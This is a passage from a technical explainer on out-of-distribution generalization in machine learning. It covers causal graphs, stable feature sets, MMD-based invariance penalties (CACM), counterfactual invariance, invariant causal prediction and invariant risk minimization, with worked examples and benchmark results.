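Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove more generally that, for a linear causal model, the objective equals the worst-case squared error over shifts in the directions in which the training domains already differ, up to √γ times as large. The anchor may act on the features, the label or hidden variables. In their example, a hidden variable affects both the feature and the label, the causal coefficient is 1, and ordinary regression gives about 1.66. When the feature shifts by 1.8, the best coefficient lies between these two values. They also show that if the hidden variable shifts instead,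 the causal coefficient can do worse than ordinary regression at every size of shift.

The guarantee covers added constants but not a change in the slope b. It also requires choosing γ, which means guessing how much larger future shifts will be than past ones. In *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift*, Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria (2018) consider this a drawback in safety-critical uses, where the new domain may be very different from the old ones. But if someone can make a reasonable guess, setting γ = ∞ gives up accuracy to protect against shifts that will not happen.

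### Stable sets can contain effects of the label

The minimax result assumes every feature could change, but a graph with a domain node also shows which features the domain does not affect. Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria use such graphs, Pearl and Bareinboim's "selection diagrams", to decide which predictors will transfer. A set of features is stable if conditioning on it d-separates the label from the domain node, which makes P(Y | those features) the same in every domain.

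Suppose that hospitals differ only in how many of their patients smoke, that smoking causes lung cancer, and that lung cancer causes chest pain in the same way everywhere:

E → smoking → cancer → pain.

Given smoking and pain together, smoking blocks the only path from E to cancer, so the pair is stable although pain is an effect of the label. Bayes' rule gives the same answer:

P(cancer | smoking, pain) ∝ P(cancer | smoking) P(pain | cancer),

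and neither factor on the right depends on the hospital. Pain alone is not stable, because the path through smoking stays open. Where more patients smoke, more of those with chest pain have cancer.

In the numerical example, this corresponds to fixing b at 1 and letting only the distribution of X₁ change. Then (X₁ + X₂)/2 has an error of 0.5 in every domain, half that of the parent predictor, so leaving out X₂ needlessly doubles the worst-case error. This doesn't contradict the minimax theorem, because the family of domains is smaller and no longer includes one in which X₂ is noise.

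The full example in Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria's paper adds aspirin, which relieves chest pain. Doctors prescribe it to smokers because smoking also raises the risk of heart disease, and hospitals differ in their prescription policy. The arrows are

smoking → cancer, smoking → aspirin, cancer → pain, aspirin → pain, E → aspirin.

| Features used | Stable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Colliders at aspirin and at pain block both paths from E |
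| Smoking | Yes | It is the only parent of cancer |
| Aspirin | No | Conditioning on aspirin opens E → aspirin ← smoking → cancer |
| Smoking, pain | No | Conditioning on pain opens E → aspirin → pain ← cancer |
| Smoking, aspirin, pain | Yes | Smoking blocks one path and aspirin the other |

Adding one feature can make a model unstable across hospitals, and adding another can make it stable again. For example, a patient's pain is hard to interpret without knowing whether they took aspirin, and the share of patients who took it depends on the hospital's policy. If the record includes aspirin use, that policy no longer affects how the model should interpret pain.

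### When no useful set is stable

If the hospital has no record of smoking, every non-empty set of features in this example is unstable. Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria then use an interventional distribution, in a method they call graph surgery. They delete the arrows into aspirin, as if a lottery had decided who took it, and predict from

P(cancer | pain, do(aspirin)) ∝ P(cancer) P(pain | cancer, aspirin).

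In this imagined hospital, aspirin is no longer a sign that the patient smokes, but it still helps interpret the pain. Both factors are the same in every real hospital and can be estimated from the training data. In simulations, the error barely changed with the policy and was lower than that of a model with no features. Ordinary regression still had lower error when the policy was close to the training policy.

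Hidden variables sometimes make it impossible to compute such a distribution from the observed data. An existing algorithm detects these cases, and the method then tries smaller sets of features. *A Universal Hierarchy of Shift-Stable Distributions* adds a counterfactual calculation that can remove a single arrow into a variable, whereas an intervention deletes all of them, including the stable ones. In a linear model, this means subtracting one parent's contribution from the variable and keeping the rest. The counterfactual calculation requires stronger assumptions about the functions involved.

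Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2021) prove in *Which Invariance Should We Transfer?* that a model should sometimes leave out features with stable mechanisms, even if it intervenes on the unstable ones. In their counterexample, which has three binary variables, the label affects an unstable variable, and both affect a stable one.

Here is an invented case with the same graph. One patient in five is ill, and each patient takes one of two tests. Test A is positive for every ill patient and for a quarter of the healthy ones. The result of test B is unrelated to the illness. Clinics differ in how they choose the test, and a patient's condition may influence the choice. Graph surgery gives a 50% probability of illness after a positive test A, 0% after a negative one, and 20% after test B. A model that always outputs 20% has a mean squared error of 0.16 in every clinic.

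In a clinic that gives everyone test A, graph surgery does better, with an error of 0.10. But suppose a clinic gives test A to all the healthy patients and test B to all the ill ones. Then the ill patients all get a prediction of 20% and a quarter of the healthy ones get 50%, so the error is 0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.5² = 0.178. By the worst-case standard, the model should have ignored the test, even though the test is perfectly stable.

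Liu and colleagues also show that using all the stable features is optimal if the label has no arrow to any descendant of its unstable children. The example doesn't meet this condition, because the test result depends on both the illness and the choice of test. When the condition fails, they estimate each candidate's worst-case error by searching for the most damaging mechanism for the unstable variables, and keep the candidate with the smallest error. The clinic that makes surgery fail here is strange, so the result is more an objection to the minimax criterion than to using a good test.

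### The Markov blanket

Smoking, aspirin and pain form the Markov blanket of cancer in that graph. A variable's Markov blanket contains its parents, its children and its children's other parents. It is the smallest set that makes the variable independent of everything else in the graph, so no further feature can improve the prediction.

In *Integrating Markov Blanket Discovery into Causal Representation Learning for Domain Generalization*, Yin, Wang and colleagues therefore propose keeping the whole blanket. They learn a set of latent factors from the input, then drop each factor that adds no information about the label once the others are known. An advantage of this method is that it doesn't require finding out which factors are parents and which are children. They argue that the blanket blocks every path between the domain and the label, so the predictor is invariant as well as informative.

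The invariance claim fails if the domain variable E points at a child of the label. E is then another parent of that child, so it belongs to the label's blanket, and conditioning on the blanket's other members doesn't make the label independent of the domain. In the X₁, Y, X₂ example with a varying b, the blanket contains both features, and P(Y | X₁, X₂) changes from domain to domain. Yin and colleagues use coloured digits as an example and place colour outside the blanket, but in the usual version of that data set, colour is a child of the label and its mechanism changes between domains.

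Rojas-Carulla and colleagues state this more carefully. If the data contain no independences beyond those in the graph, the smallest stable set with the best predictions lies within the blanket but may not include all of it. This set contains all the label's parents and, in practice, the label's children with fixed mechanisms and those children's other parents. But it excludes any child that descends from another child whose mechanism changes, as the test result does in the clinic.

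The blanket is therefore a good list of candidate features, and the arrows from E show which ones to keep. Searching pooled data for informative features can find the blanket, but it won't show which of those features are unstable.

### Using unstable features after seeing the new domain

A model that drops an unstable feature loses useful information. At b = −1, the parent predictor has an error of 1 and the best predictor has an error of 0.5. The best predictor depends on b, which nobody knows in advance, but unlabelled data from the new domain may be enough to find it.

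Eastwood, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier*, propose using the stable features to teach the model how to use the unstable ones. The model first predicts labels in the new domain from the stable features alone. It then uses these predictions as rough labels to learn how the unstable features relate to the label in that domain, and combines both kinds of feature. The method assumes that the stable and unstable features are independent given the label.

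In the linear example, X₁ is the rough label. Since X₂ = bX₁ + bN_Y + N₂, a regression of X₂ on X₁ in the new domain has slope b, and no true labels are needed. With b known, the best prediction is

(X₁ + bX₂)/(1 + b²).

At b = −1 this is (X₁ − X₂)/2, and the error is 0.5.

The same idea works for binary labels, even though the rough labels contain mistakes. Suppose, as in the earlier example of partially informative features, that S agrees with the label 75% of the time and Z agreed with it 90% of the time in training. Let q be the new rate of agreement between Z and the label. Z and S then agree at a rate of 0.75q + 0.25(1 − q). If they agree on 30% of the unlabelled data, q must be 10%. A model that makes this correction learns to predict the opposite of Z and is right 90% of the time. A model that uses only S is right 75% of the time, and one that still follows Z as in training is right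 10% of the time.

Both calculations depend on the independence assumption. If X₁ also had a direct effect c on X₂, the slope would be b + c, and we could not tell from it how much of the relationship runs through the label. The stable features must also predict the label better than chance. If S agreed with the label only half the time, Z would agree with S half the time whatever q was.

Other methods are possible when some labels from the new domain are available. In one, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues treat the unstable features as missing from the training domains and estimate a joint distribution from all the data with an algorithm for missing values. The method uses the training domains to help estimate the stable relationship, but estimates how the unstable features behave from the new domain alone. They offer no guarantee for this method.

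### When the model can't see the parents

The parents in these examples are recorded numbers. When they are latent, an invariant P(Y | S) doesn't guarantee an invariant P(Y | X).

If X has no further information about the label once S is known, as in LaCIM, then

P(Y | X = x, E = e) = Σₛ P(Y | S = s) P(S = s | X = x, E = e).

The first factor in the sum is invariant. The second is the probability of each possible S behind this particular input. By Bayes' rule it is proportional to

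Σ_z P(X = x | S = s, Z = z) P(S = s, Z = z | E = e),

which contains the domain's own distribution of S and Z. If only one value of S could have produced x, this distribution has no influence. Otherwise it decides between the candidates.

Dogs make up 74% of the animals on grass in Anna's photographs, 50% in Ben's and 26% in Carla's. Suppose a blurred photograph shows an animal on grass, and a dog is three times as likely as a cat to produce the outline. The probability that the animal is a dog is then 90% if Anna took the photograph, 75% if Ben did and 51% if Carla did. P(Y | S) is the same for all three photographers, but the photograph is a collider, so conditioning on it links the label to the photographer.

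Vuong and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that if two values of the causal factors can produce the same input, both values give the same distribution of labels. Blurred photographs violate this assumption when the same image could come from a cat or a dog. When the assumption holds, there is a representation φ(X) for which P(Y | φ(X)) equals P(Y | S) in every domain.

The best predictor can change between domains even without a spurious feature. Suppose that in the linear example an instrument records X₁ with added noise of variance 1, and that this reading is the model's only input. If X₁ has variance 1, the best prediction of Y is 0.5 times the reading. In a domain where X₁ has variance 4 but the label's mechanism and the instrument are the same, the best prediction is 0.8 times the reading, because X₁ accounts for more of the variation in the readings.

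## How does the graph choose the training constraint?

When the label's parents S are latent, a developer can't select them directly from the input. But the graph shows which recorded variables S is independent of, and training can push the representation φ(X) towards the same independences. Kaur and colleagues use d-separation to list the independences that S satisfies, then add a penalty to the training loss that grows as φ(X) violates them.

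The recipe needs a record of at least one non-causal feature Z, such as the colour of a digit or the stain on a tissue slide. Kaur and colleagues call these recorded features "attributes".

If S is independent of Z, then any function of S alone is also independent of Z, so a predictor whose output varies with Z must be using Z or something Z affects. If the relationship between Z and the label changes in a new domain, so does that predictor's loss. Kaur and colleagues prove that if a predictor violates any of the independences that S satisfies, its expected loss is different in some domain that the graph allows.

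### Three common constraints

Many existing training methods already enforce an independence, usually one that involves the domain E.

| Constraint | Meaning | Methods |
|---|---|---|
| φ(X) ⊥ E | The features have the same distribution in every domain | MMD, DANN, CORAL |
| Y ⊥ E given φ(X) | The same features imply the same label probabilities in every domain | IRM, VREx |
| φ(X) ⊥ E given Y | Among examples with the same label, the features have the same distribution in every domain | C-MMD, CDANN |

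Methods in the same row compare different statistics. MMD compares whole distributions of features, while CORAL compares only their covariances. DANN trains a second network to predict the domain from the features, and trains the features to make those predictions fail. C-MMD and CDANN apply MMD and DANN separately for each label. IRM compares the expected label given the features, and VREx compares the average loss in each domain. A developer can also use a recorded attribute Z in place of E.

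### Computing the penalty

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which gives one of these methods its name, measures how far apart two distributions are. Take a large set of smooth functions, and find the one whose average differs most between the two distributions. That difference is the MMD. In practice nobody has to search for the function, because a kernel k(u, v), a measure of how similar two points are, gives the answer directly. For samples u₁, …, uₙ and v₁, …, vₘ, the standard estimate, as given in *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026), is

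MMD² = mean of k(uᵢ, uⱼ) over i ≠ j + mean of k(vᵢ, vⱼ) over i ≠ j − 2 × mean of k(uᵢ, vⱼ).

The MMD between two samples is large when the points in each sample are closer to one another than to the points in the other sample. A common kernel is the Gaussian, k(u, v) = exp(−‖u − v‖²/2σ²), which is 1 for identical points and near 0 for distant ones. With this kernel, the true MMD is zero only if the two distributions are equal. *Finite-Sample Unbiased Variance of MMD under Unbalanced Sampling* (2026) gives a common rule of setting the width σ to the median distance between pairs of points.

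Suppose a network gives scores of 0 and 1 to two red digits and scores of 2 and 3 to two green ones, with σ = 1. The similarity within each colour is 0.61, and the average similarity between colours is 0.22, so MMD² = 0.61 + 0.61 − 0.44, or about 0.77. If the green digits also scored 0 and 1, the estimate would be −0.39. The true value can't be negative, but an unbiased estimate from four digits can be off by that much in either direction.

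The formula is differentiable, so ordinary training can adjust the network to reduce it. To enforce φ(X) ⊥ Z given Y, the developer computes, for each label, an MMD between the features of examples with different values of Z, then adds up the results. Conditioning on the domain as well requires a separate computation for every combination of label and domain, and the groups being compared can be very small. Kaur and colleagues train on batches of 64 digits per domain. If colour matches the label 90% of the time, such a batch contains only about three digits of each label in the rarer colour.

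### The right constraint for each type of attribute

S and Z both help produce the input X, so one path between them is always S → X ← Z. The collider at X blocks this path, so whether S and Z are independent depends on the other paths between them.

An independent attribute, such as a rotation unrelated to the digit, has no other path to S, so it is independent of S whether or not we condition on the label.

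If the label causes the attribute, the path S → Y → Z is an open chain, and conditioning on Y blocks it. In the earlier case, S agrees with the label 75% of the time and Z agrees with it 90% of the time, so S and Z agree 70% of the time. A penalty on any dependence between φ(X) and Z would therefore penalize the use of S. Among examples with the same label, S agrees with that label 75% of the time whatever Z is, so a penalty on dependence within each label does not penalize the use of S.

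If Y and Z share a hidden common cause U, the path is S → Y ← U → Z. Y is a collider on this path, so conditioning on Y links S and Z. For example, suppose S and U are fair coins, Z is a copy of U, and the label is positive if either coin shows heads. Among the positive examples, S must be heads when Z is tails, but it is heads only half the time when Z is heads. The penalty that conditions on the label would therefore discourage the model from using S.

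Selection creates the path S → Y → inclusion ← Z, which is open because the data contain only the included examples. Conditioning on Y blocks it again. Kaur and colleagues add that either S must determine the label or the label noise must be unrelated to whatever drives the selection. Otherwise, selection changes P(Y | S).

| How Z goes with the label | S ⊥ Z? | S ⊥ Z given Y? |
|---|---|---|
| Independent of the label | Yes | Yes |
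| Caused by the label | No | Yes |
| Confounded with the label | Yes | No |
| Selected together with the label | No | Yes |

Neither constraint is right in every row, so a method that always applies the same one will fail on some data. Kaur and colleagues prove this and think it explains why benchmark studies keep finding that a method that does well on one kind of shift does badly on another. When they tested both constraints on small synthetic data sets, conditioning on the label gave better test accuracy if the label caused the attribute or selection linked them, and worse accuracy if the two were confounded.

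The proof covers only independences between S and the attributes, with the domain counted as an attribute. It does not cover the constraint behind IRM and VREx, Y ⊥ E given S, which holds in all four cases because the recipe assumes that P(Y | S) is the same in every domain. But this constraint is not enough on its own, because a representation that contains both S and the digit's rotation also satisfies it, and a model that uses rotation can fail at a new angle.

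The choice is easier when the label Y causes the informative features, rather than the reverse. If S now stands for those features, Y can't be a collider on a path between S and Z, because the arrow runs from Y to S. In an appendix, Kaur and colleagues show that S ⊥ Z given Y then holds for all four types of attribute. Conditioning on the label is therefore a mistake only when S causes the label and a hidden common cause links the label to the attribute.

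### When S itself varies with the domain

So far we have assumed that S has the same distribution in every domain. But one hospital may see older patients than another, or one country may have more cows. The domain E then affects both S and Z, so S ← E → Z is an open fork. Conditioning on E blocks it, but conditioning on the label Y alone does not. The constraints that still hold are therefore S ⊥ Z given E for independent and confounded attributes, and S ⊥ Z given Y and E for independent, label-caused and selected ones.

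The constraint φ(X) ⊥ E fails because S depends on E. Enforcing it with a method such as DANN would remove part of S from the representation. Kaur and colleagues advise conditioning on the domain whenever it is unclear whether S depends on E, although this makes the groups smaller and the penalty noisier.

Conditioning on the domain is not enough if S and Z also share a hidden cause U within each domain, as they do in LaCIM's photographs of cats and dogs, because no recorded variable blocks the path S ← U → Z. S then satisfies neither version of the constraint, so the recipe gives no constraint to enforce. Veitch and colleagues call this the main limitation of their penalties, which would then discard more information than necessary.

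### The CACM algorithm and its tests

Kaur and colleagues call their algorithm Causally Adaptive Constraint Minimization (CACM). The user states the type of each attribute, or supplies a causal graph if the four types don't fit. For each attribute the algorithm checks whether the graph d-separates it from S, at first given nothing and then given subsets of the other recorded variables. It trains the network to minimize

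prediction loss + Σ_Z λ_Z × penalty_Z,

where λ_Z sets the weight of each penalty. For an attribute that the label causes, the penalty is

Σₑ Σ_y Σ_{i<j} MMD(P(φ(X) | zᵢ, y, e), P(φ(X) | zⱼ, y, e)),

which compares every pair of attribute values within each label and domain. For a confounded attribute, the sum over labels drops out. For an independent attribute, the algorithm compares whole domains where it can. The slides from one hospital may have many slightly different stains, and pooling them gives larger groups.

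The main test uses handwritten digits in two classes. In the training domains, the digits are rotated by 15° and 60°, and colour agrees with the label 90% and 80% of the time. In the test domain, the digits are rotated by 90° and colour agrees with the label 10% of the time. A quarter of the labels are wrong at random, so the best achievable accuracy is 75%, and guessing gives about 50%. IB-IRM in the table is IRM with an added penalty on the amount of information in the features.

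| Method | Colour shifts | Rotation shifts | Both shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 30.9% | 61.9% | 25.2% |
| IRM | 50.0% | 61.2% | 39.6% |
| IB-IRM | 49.9% | 61.4% | 49.3% |
| MMD | 29.7% | 62.2% | 24.1% |
| C-MMD | 29.4% | 62.3% | 32.2% |
| CACM | 70.4% | 62.4% | 54.1% |

When only colour shifts, CACM comes close to the best achievable accuracy. When colour and rotation both shift, it beats ERM and the 14 other methods in the comparison, but its 54.1% accuracy is barely better than guessing. When only rotation shifts, it has no real advantage, as expected, because MMD, DANN and CORAL enforce the same constraint in that case.

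The colour result depends on information that only CACM had, the colour of each digit. The other methods received only the images and the domains. Both training domains contain about as many red digits as green ones, so colour satisfies φ(X) ⊥ E and the MMD method doesn't penalise it. C-MMD can detect colour only because colour agrees with the label 90% of the time in one domain and 80% in the other. CACM compares red digits with green ones directly. To test whether the extra information fully explained the result, Kaur and colleagues gave the attribute to every method on a synthetic data set. CACM reached 89.3%, and no other method exceeded 80%, whether or not the attribute also defined the domains.

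The small NORB data set contains photographs of toys in five categories. In the training images, the lighting depends on the category, and the camera angle varies independently. CACM scored 85.4% when the lighting shifted, compared with 65.5% for ERM and 66.7% for the next best method. When lighting and angle both shifted, it scored 69.6%, compared with 64.0% for ERM.

This data set also gives the most direct evidence that the choice of constraint matters, because the same algorithm was run with four different ones. Accuracy under the lighting shift was 72.7% with φ(X) ⊥ Z, 76.2% when conditioning on the domain, 79.7% when conditioning on the label, and 85.4% when conditioning on both. The domains contain different toys, so S varies between them and the correct constraint under the graph conditions on both. On the digits, where S has the same distribution in each domain, also conditioning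 on the domain raised accuracy only from 69.7% to 70.4%. Even the wrong constraints beat ERM, but only with a well-chosen weight. As the weight on one of them grew, accuracy fell below 40%, while results with the correct constraint stayed steady.

Waterbirds is less favourable to the theory. Its images show land birds and water birds pasted onto backgrounds that usually match the bird, and the score is the accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background. CACM scored 84.5%, against 66.0% for ERM. But most of the other methods used the backgrounds as domains, so C-MMD enforced the same independence as CACM with the same information. C-MMD scored only 77.0%, slightly below the 78.5% for DANN, which enforces the wrong independence. At least part of CACM's lead must therefore come from the implementation or the tuning. In a harder version that adds darkness to some training images and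 rain to the test images, CACM scored 70.5%, ERM 37.0% and the best other method 64.7%.

In all these experiments, Kaur and colleagues tuned the methods on validation images distributed like the test domain. This is common, but a developer facing a new domain would have no such images and could easily choose a worse penalty weight.

### Counterfactual invariance

Veitch and colleagues earlier studied the case of a single attribute Z, which needs only one training domain. They can't check counterfactual invariance directly, because nobody observes the same review written with another sentiment. Instead, they derive an independence condition that any counterfactually invariant predictor must satisfy in ordinary data. If the label causes the text, the prediction must be independent of Z given the label. If the text causes the label and a hidden cause links Z to the label, the prediction must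 be independent of Z without conditioning. If selection creates the link instead, the prediction must again be independent of Z given the label, as long as the association between Z and the label is purely spurious.

They tested this by fine-tuning BERT, a language model from 2018, on Amazon clothing reviews. In one experiment the label was the star rating, which the review text explains, and Z was a random coin flip that turned words such as "the" into "thexxxxx". They then reversed the coin flip for each test review. The prediction changed for 1.4% of reviews with the correct penalty and for at least 2.8% with the other. Making the other penalty strong enough to help also lowered accuracy.

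The wrong penalty did more harm when Z was the review's sentiment and the task was to predict whether the product had a "Clothing" tag. Veitch and colleagues tested the models by swapping positive and negative adjectives. The penalty that doesn't condition on the label made the predictions more sensitive to the swap than using no penalty. That same penalty was the right one for predicting "helpful" votes, where readers vote based on the text, and it gave the most robust accuracy. The model without a penalty did worse than chance once the association between sentiment and votes had reversed.

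In the review experiments, the researchers set the strength of the association themselves. They also used a data set in which an association arose by accident. The task was to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, and annotators often used words like "not" when they had to write a contradiction. Conditioning the penalty on the label improved accuracy in the worst group of examples but slightly reduced overall accuracy, while the unconditional penalty did no better than ordinary training. Too heavy a penalty made the model give the same answer to every input.

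### Why satisfying the constraint isn't enough

A constant prediction satisfies φ(X) ⊥ Z and other forms of invariance. A model can also satisfy φ(X) ⊥ Z even if changing Z changes its output. For example, let Z be a fair coin, and let the model output 1 if Z differs from a second, independent fair coin and 0 otherwise. The output is independent of Z, but changing Z while the second coin stays fixed always changes the output.

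Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, use this example and prove more generally that no set of independences limits how often a yes-or-no prediction would change if Z changed. They also show that in almost every causal model with only discrete variables, a counterfactually invariant predictor can use only variables that Z doesn't affect, so if Z affects everything in the input, the predictor must be constant.

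"Almost every" has a technical meaning: it excludes cases where two influences cancel exactly, which are treated as too rare to count. A developer may be content with a prediction that rarely changes, and the adjective swaps suggest that the right penalty helps. But that finding comes from experiments on particular data sets, so someone who needs the property has to test for it with altered inputs rather than rely on a low penalty.

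The penalties also do nothing about unrecorded attributes, but many data sets do record useful ones. Kaur and colleagues list the year and region of satellite images, the hospital that supplied a tissue slide, and the demographic groups mentioned in online comments. They classify the year and the hospital as independent of the label, and the region and the demographic groups as confounded with it.

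The data often can't settle an attribute's type, so people usually have to judge it themselves, and they can disagree. Kaur and colleagues give the example of a model for diagnosing disease that relied on whether the patient was lying down, because patients lying down were more likely to be ill. They call position a confounded attribute, but one could also argue that illness makes people lie down, which would make position an effect of the label. If the model's other features are causes of the label, the two readings require different constraints.

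*Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (Behnam and Wang, 2026) tries to avoid this judgement. Its method, SaCRL, measures how badly the representation violates each of the three constraints on φ(X), Y and E, and gives the most weight to the one it violates least. Behnam and Wang argue that a model can satisfy the right constraint and still predict well, whereas the wrong one forces it to discard useful features. The method needs training domains that differ in enough ways to distinguish the constraints. For instance, when the label causes the attribute and S has the same distribution in every domain, S satisfies all three.

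On a version of the coloured digits, SaCRL scored 45.2% and ERM 27.2%, although guessing would do slightly better than SaCRL. SaCRL chose the constraint that conditions on the label in 92% of runs. A method that always enforces this constraint scored only 10.3%, so the right choice doesn't guarantee a good result. On PACS, a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, none of the three constraints held exactly, and average accuracy rose from 62.2% to 64.3%. Behnam and Wang chose the penalty weight by accuracy on the test domain, and in the PACS comparison they kept the main image network frozen. When they trained the whole network and tested it on the photographs, SaCRL scored 95.0% and ERM 95.1%.

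## Can invariant features be found without drawing the graph?

The penalties that Kaur and colleagues use depend on someone's judgement about how each recorded attribute became associated with the label. Other methods avoid this judgement by looking for features whose relationship with the label is the same in every training domain. These methods still assume that a causal graph exists and that the label's mechanism is stable, but nobody has to draw the graph.

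### Testing every subset of features

*Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) proposed invariant causal prediction, a method for recorded features. For every subset of the features, it tests whether P(Y | subset) is the same in every domain. It then returns only the features shared by all the subsets that pass.

The earlier linear example has X₁ → Y → X₂, with Y = X₁ + N_Y and X₂ = bY + N₂. Here, b is 1 in one domain and −1 in the other. The middle columns of the table give the best prediction of Y from each subset of features.

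| Subset | b = 1 | b = −1 | Result | Result if the mean of X₁ also shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | Pass | Fail |
| X₁ | X₁ | X₁ | Pass | Pass |
| X₂ | 2X₂/3 | −2X₂/3 | Fail | Fail |
| X₁ and X₂ | (X₁ + X₂)/2 | (X₁ − X₂)/2 | Fail | Fail |

The empty set passes because the label has the same distribution in both domains. It shares no features with {X₁}, so the method returns nothing. Now suppose X₁ also averages 2 instead of 0 in the second domain. The average label then changes too, so the empty set fails and the method returns X₁.

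The change in b could only rule out X₂. Showing that X₁ is a cause requires data with a change that reaches the label through X₁. Peters and colleagues prove that, in linear models with normal noise, the method finds all the parents if, for each feature, some domain has a suitable intervention on that feature alone. One extra domain is enough if it changes the noise of every feature at once. The researcher doesn't need to know which features changed, but the interventions must not act on the label itself.

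If each test wrongly rejects an invariant subset at most 5% of the time, then with at least 95% probability every feature the method returns is a true parent. This holds because the full set of parents is one of the subsets tested, and as long as it passes, the features common to all passing subsets can't include a non-parent. The number of other tests doesn't affect this guarantee. The main version of the guarantee assumes that no hidden variable affects both the label and its causes.

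Peters and colleagues illustrate the test with data from gene-knockout experiments. The activity of one gene varied more when the experimenters had knocked out other genes, so the empty set failed. Given the activity of a second gene, the difference was no longer significant. The method therefore returns that second gene, or nothing if some subset without it also passes.

This caution means the method often returns few features or none. With a single domain, it has nothing to compare and returns none. The search also takes a lot of computation, because each extra feature doubles the number of subsets. Twenty features have about a million subsets, and 40 have about a trillion. Peters and colleagues suggest limiting the size of the subsets or first discarding features that don't help to predict the label. The second option lowers the guarantee from 95% to 90%.

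They also offer a faster test that fits one regression to the pooled data and checks whether its errors have the same mean and variance in each domain. In the example, this test wrongly accepts {X₁, X₂} because the two values of b cancel in the pooled data, so the regression gives X₂ no weight. The method still returns X₁ when the mean of X₁ shifts. Wrongly accepting a subset can remove a true cause from the answer, but it can't add a false one.

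### Invariant risk minimization

Testing subsets doesn't help with photographs, because no subset of the pixels is the animal's shape. Invariant risk minimization (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues introduced in 2019, searches over representations instead. It looks for a φ such that one final layer f is the best possible final layer in every training domain at once. For the usual losses, this means that the expected label given φ(X) is the same in every domain. Writing Rₑ for the average loss in domain e, the problem is to minimize

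Σₑ Rₑ(f ∘ φ), where f must minimize Rₑ(g ∘ φ) over all final layers g, in every training domain e.

This is a two-level problem, because checking a single φ means finding the best final layer for each domain. Arjovsky and colleagues considered penalizing the distance between f and each domain's best layer, but in their example this penalty jumps at exactly the solution they want. Their practical version lets φ output the prediction itself, multiplies it by a number w fixed at 1, and penalizes φ if a small change in w would reduce the loss in any domain:

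Σₑ [Rₑ(φ) + λ (dRₑ(w·φ)/dw at w = 1)²].

Suppose the linear example has training domains with b = 1 and b = 2. The predictor (X₁ + X₂)/2 is ideal for b = 1, so its penalty there is zero. At b = 2 its outputs are too large, and multiplying them by about 0.71 would reduce the squared error. The derivative there is 2, so the penalty is 4. The parent predictor X₁ has zero penalty in both domains.

In simulations with three training domains and ten-dimensional causes and effects, IRM estimated the weights of the causes more accurately than ERM or invariant causal prediction did. Invariant causal prediction rejected most of the true causes.

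### The Colored MNIST test

The best-known test of IRM is Colored MNIST. Arjovsky and colleagues gave the digits 0–4 one label and the digits 5–9 another, then made a quarter of the labels wrong. Colour matches the label 80% and 90% of the time in the two training environments, but 10% of the time in the test. Colour therefore predicts the label better than shape does in training, but is usually wrong in the test. Kaur and colleagues later reused the same label noise and colour percentages.

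| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on grey digits | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible without colour | 75% | 75% |

IRM came within about six points of a model trained without colour, although its training data did not identify colour as the problem. Arjovsky and colleagues expect methods that match features across domains within each label to do equally well on this test, because the mix of digits and labels is the same in every domain. The result also depends on the set-up, and IRM scored only 50.0% in Kaur and colleagues' 2022 version.

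### How many domains does IRM need?

Two domains aren't enough even in the linear example. With b = 1 and b = 2, the predictor (X₂ − X₁)/2 also has a penalty of zero.

| Predictor | Error at b = 1 | Error at b = 2 | Average | Error at b = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (X₂ − X₁)/2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 6.5 |

Both predictors have the same average training loss, so IRM does not favor the one that uses the parent. A third domain with another value of b would rule out (X₂ − X₁)/2. VREx would also rule it out, because that predictor's loss differs between the two domains.

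For linear models, Arjovsky and colleagues prove that an invariance across the training domains extends to all domains if there are roughly d − r + d/r sufficiently different training domains. Here d is the number of inputs and r is the rank of φ, the number of independent features it computes. The formula gives three domains for the example, but about 1,090 for a model that computes 10 features from 1,000 inputs. Arjovsky and colleagues call the formula pessimistic because two domains were enough in their digit experiment.

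In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) found exactly how many domains IRM needs to select only the invariant features in a model of classification. In their model, the label is +1 or −1, and the average of each feature has the opposite sign for the two labels. The averages of the invariant features S are the same in every domain, while those of the other features Z vary. The input is a linear mixture of S and Z, and the amount of data is unlimited. The best IRM solution uses only S if there are more domains than dimensions of Z. Otherwise, a predictor that also uses Z satisfies the IRM condition and has a lower loss.

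Suppose, for example, that a model computes two scores from the background of each photograph, one for grass and one for fences, both with noise of variance 1. In one country, the scores average 1 and 3 for cows and −1 and −3 for camels. In another, they average 3 and 1 for cows and −3 and −1 for camels. Each score's relationship with the label changes between countries, but their sum averages 4 for cows and −4 for camels in both. The sum therefore passes as an invariant feature, and using it lowers the training loss, but it fails on a coast where cows stand on bare sand.

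A third country where both scores average 3 for cows would show that their sum is not invariant. With 500 background scores, though, it would take 501 domains to rule out every such combination. With fewer domains, a combination can have exactly the same distribution given the label in every domain, so comparing domains can't distinguish it from an invariant feature. Rosenfeld and colleagues extend their results to several alternatives to IRM, including VREx. They also show that if Z separates the labels strongly enough, a predictor that uses only Z can satisfy the IRM condition and make fewer training errors than the best predictor based on S.

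### What goes wrong with nonlinear models

When the input is a nonlinear function of S and Z, adding more domains may not help either. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that looks invariant in training but behaves like ERM at test time. They draw a ball around each training domain's average value of Z, large enough to contain almost all of that domain's examples. Their predictor uses only S inside the balls and uses both S and Z, as ERM would, outside them.

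Few training examples fall outside the balls. If Z has d dimensions and the squared radius is 1.5 times d, the bound on this fraction is exp(−d/32). With 1,000 dimensions, that is about 3 in 100 trillion. The IRM penalty depends on the square of this fraction, so the penalty is far too small to measure. But if a new domain's average lies well outside the balls, almost all of its examples do too. If the relationship between Z and the label has also reversed strongly enough, the predictor is wrong more than 97% of the time.

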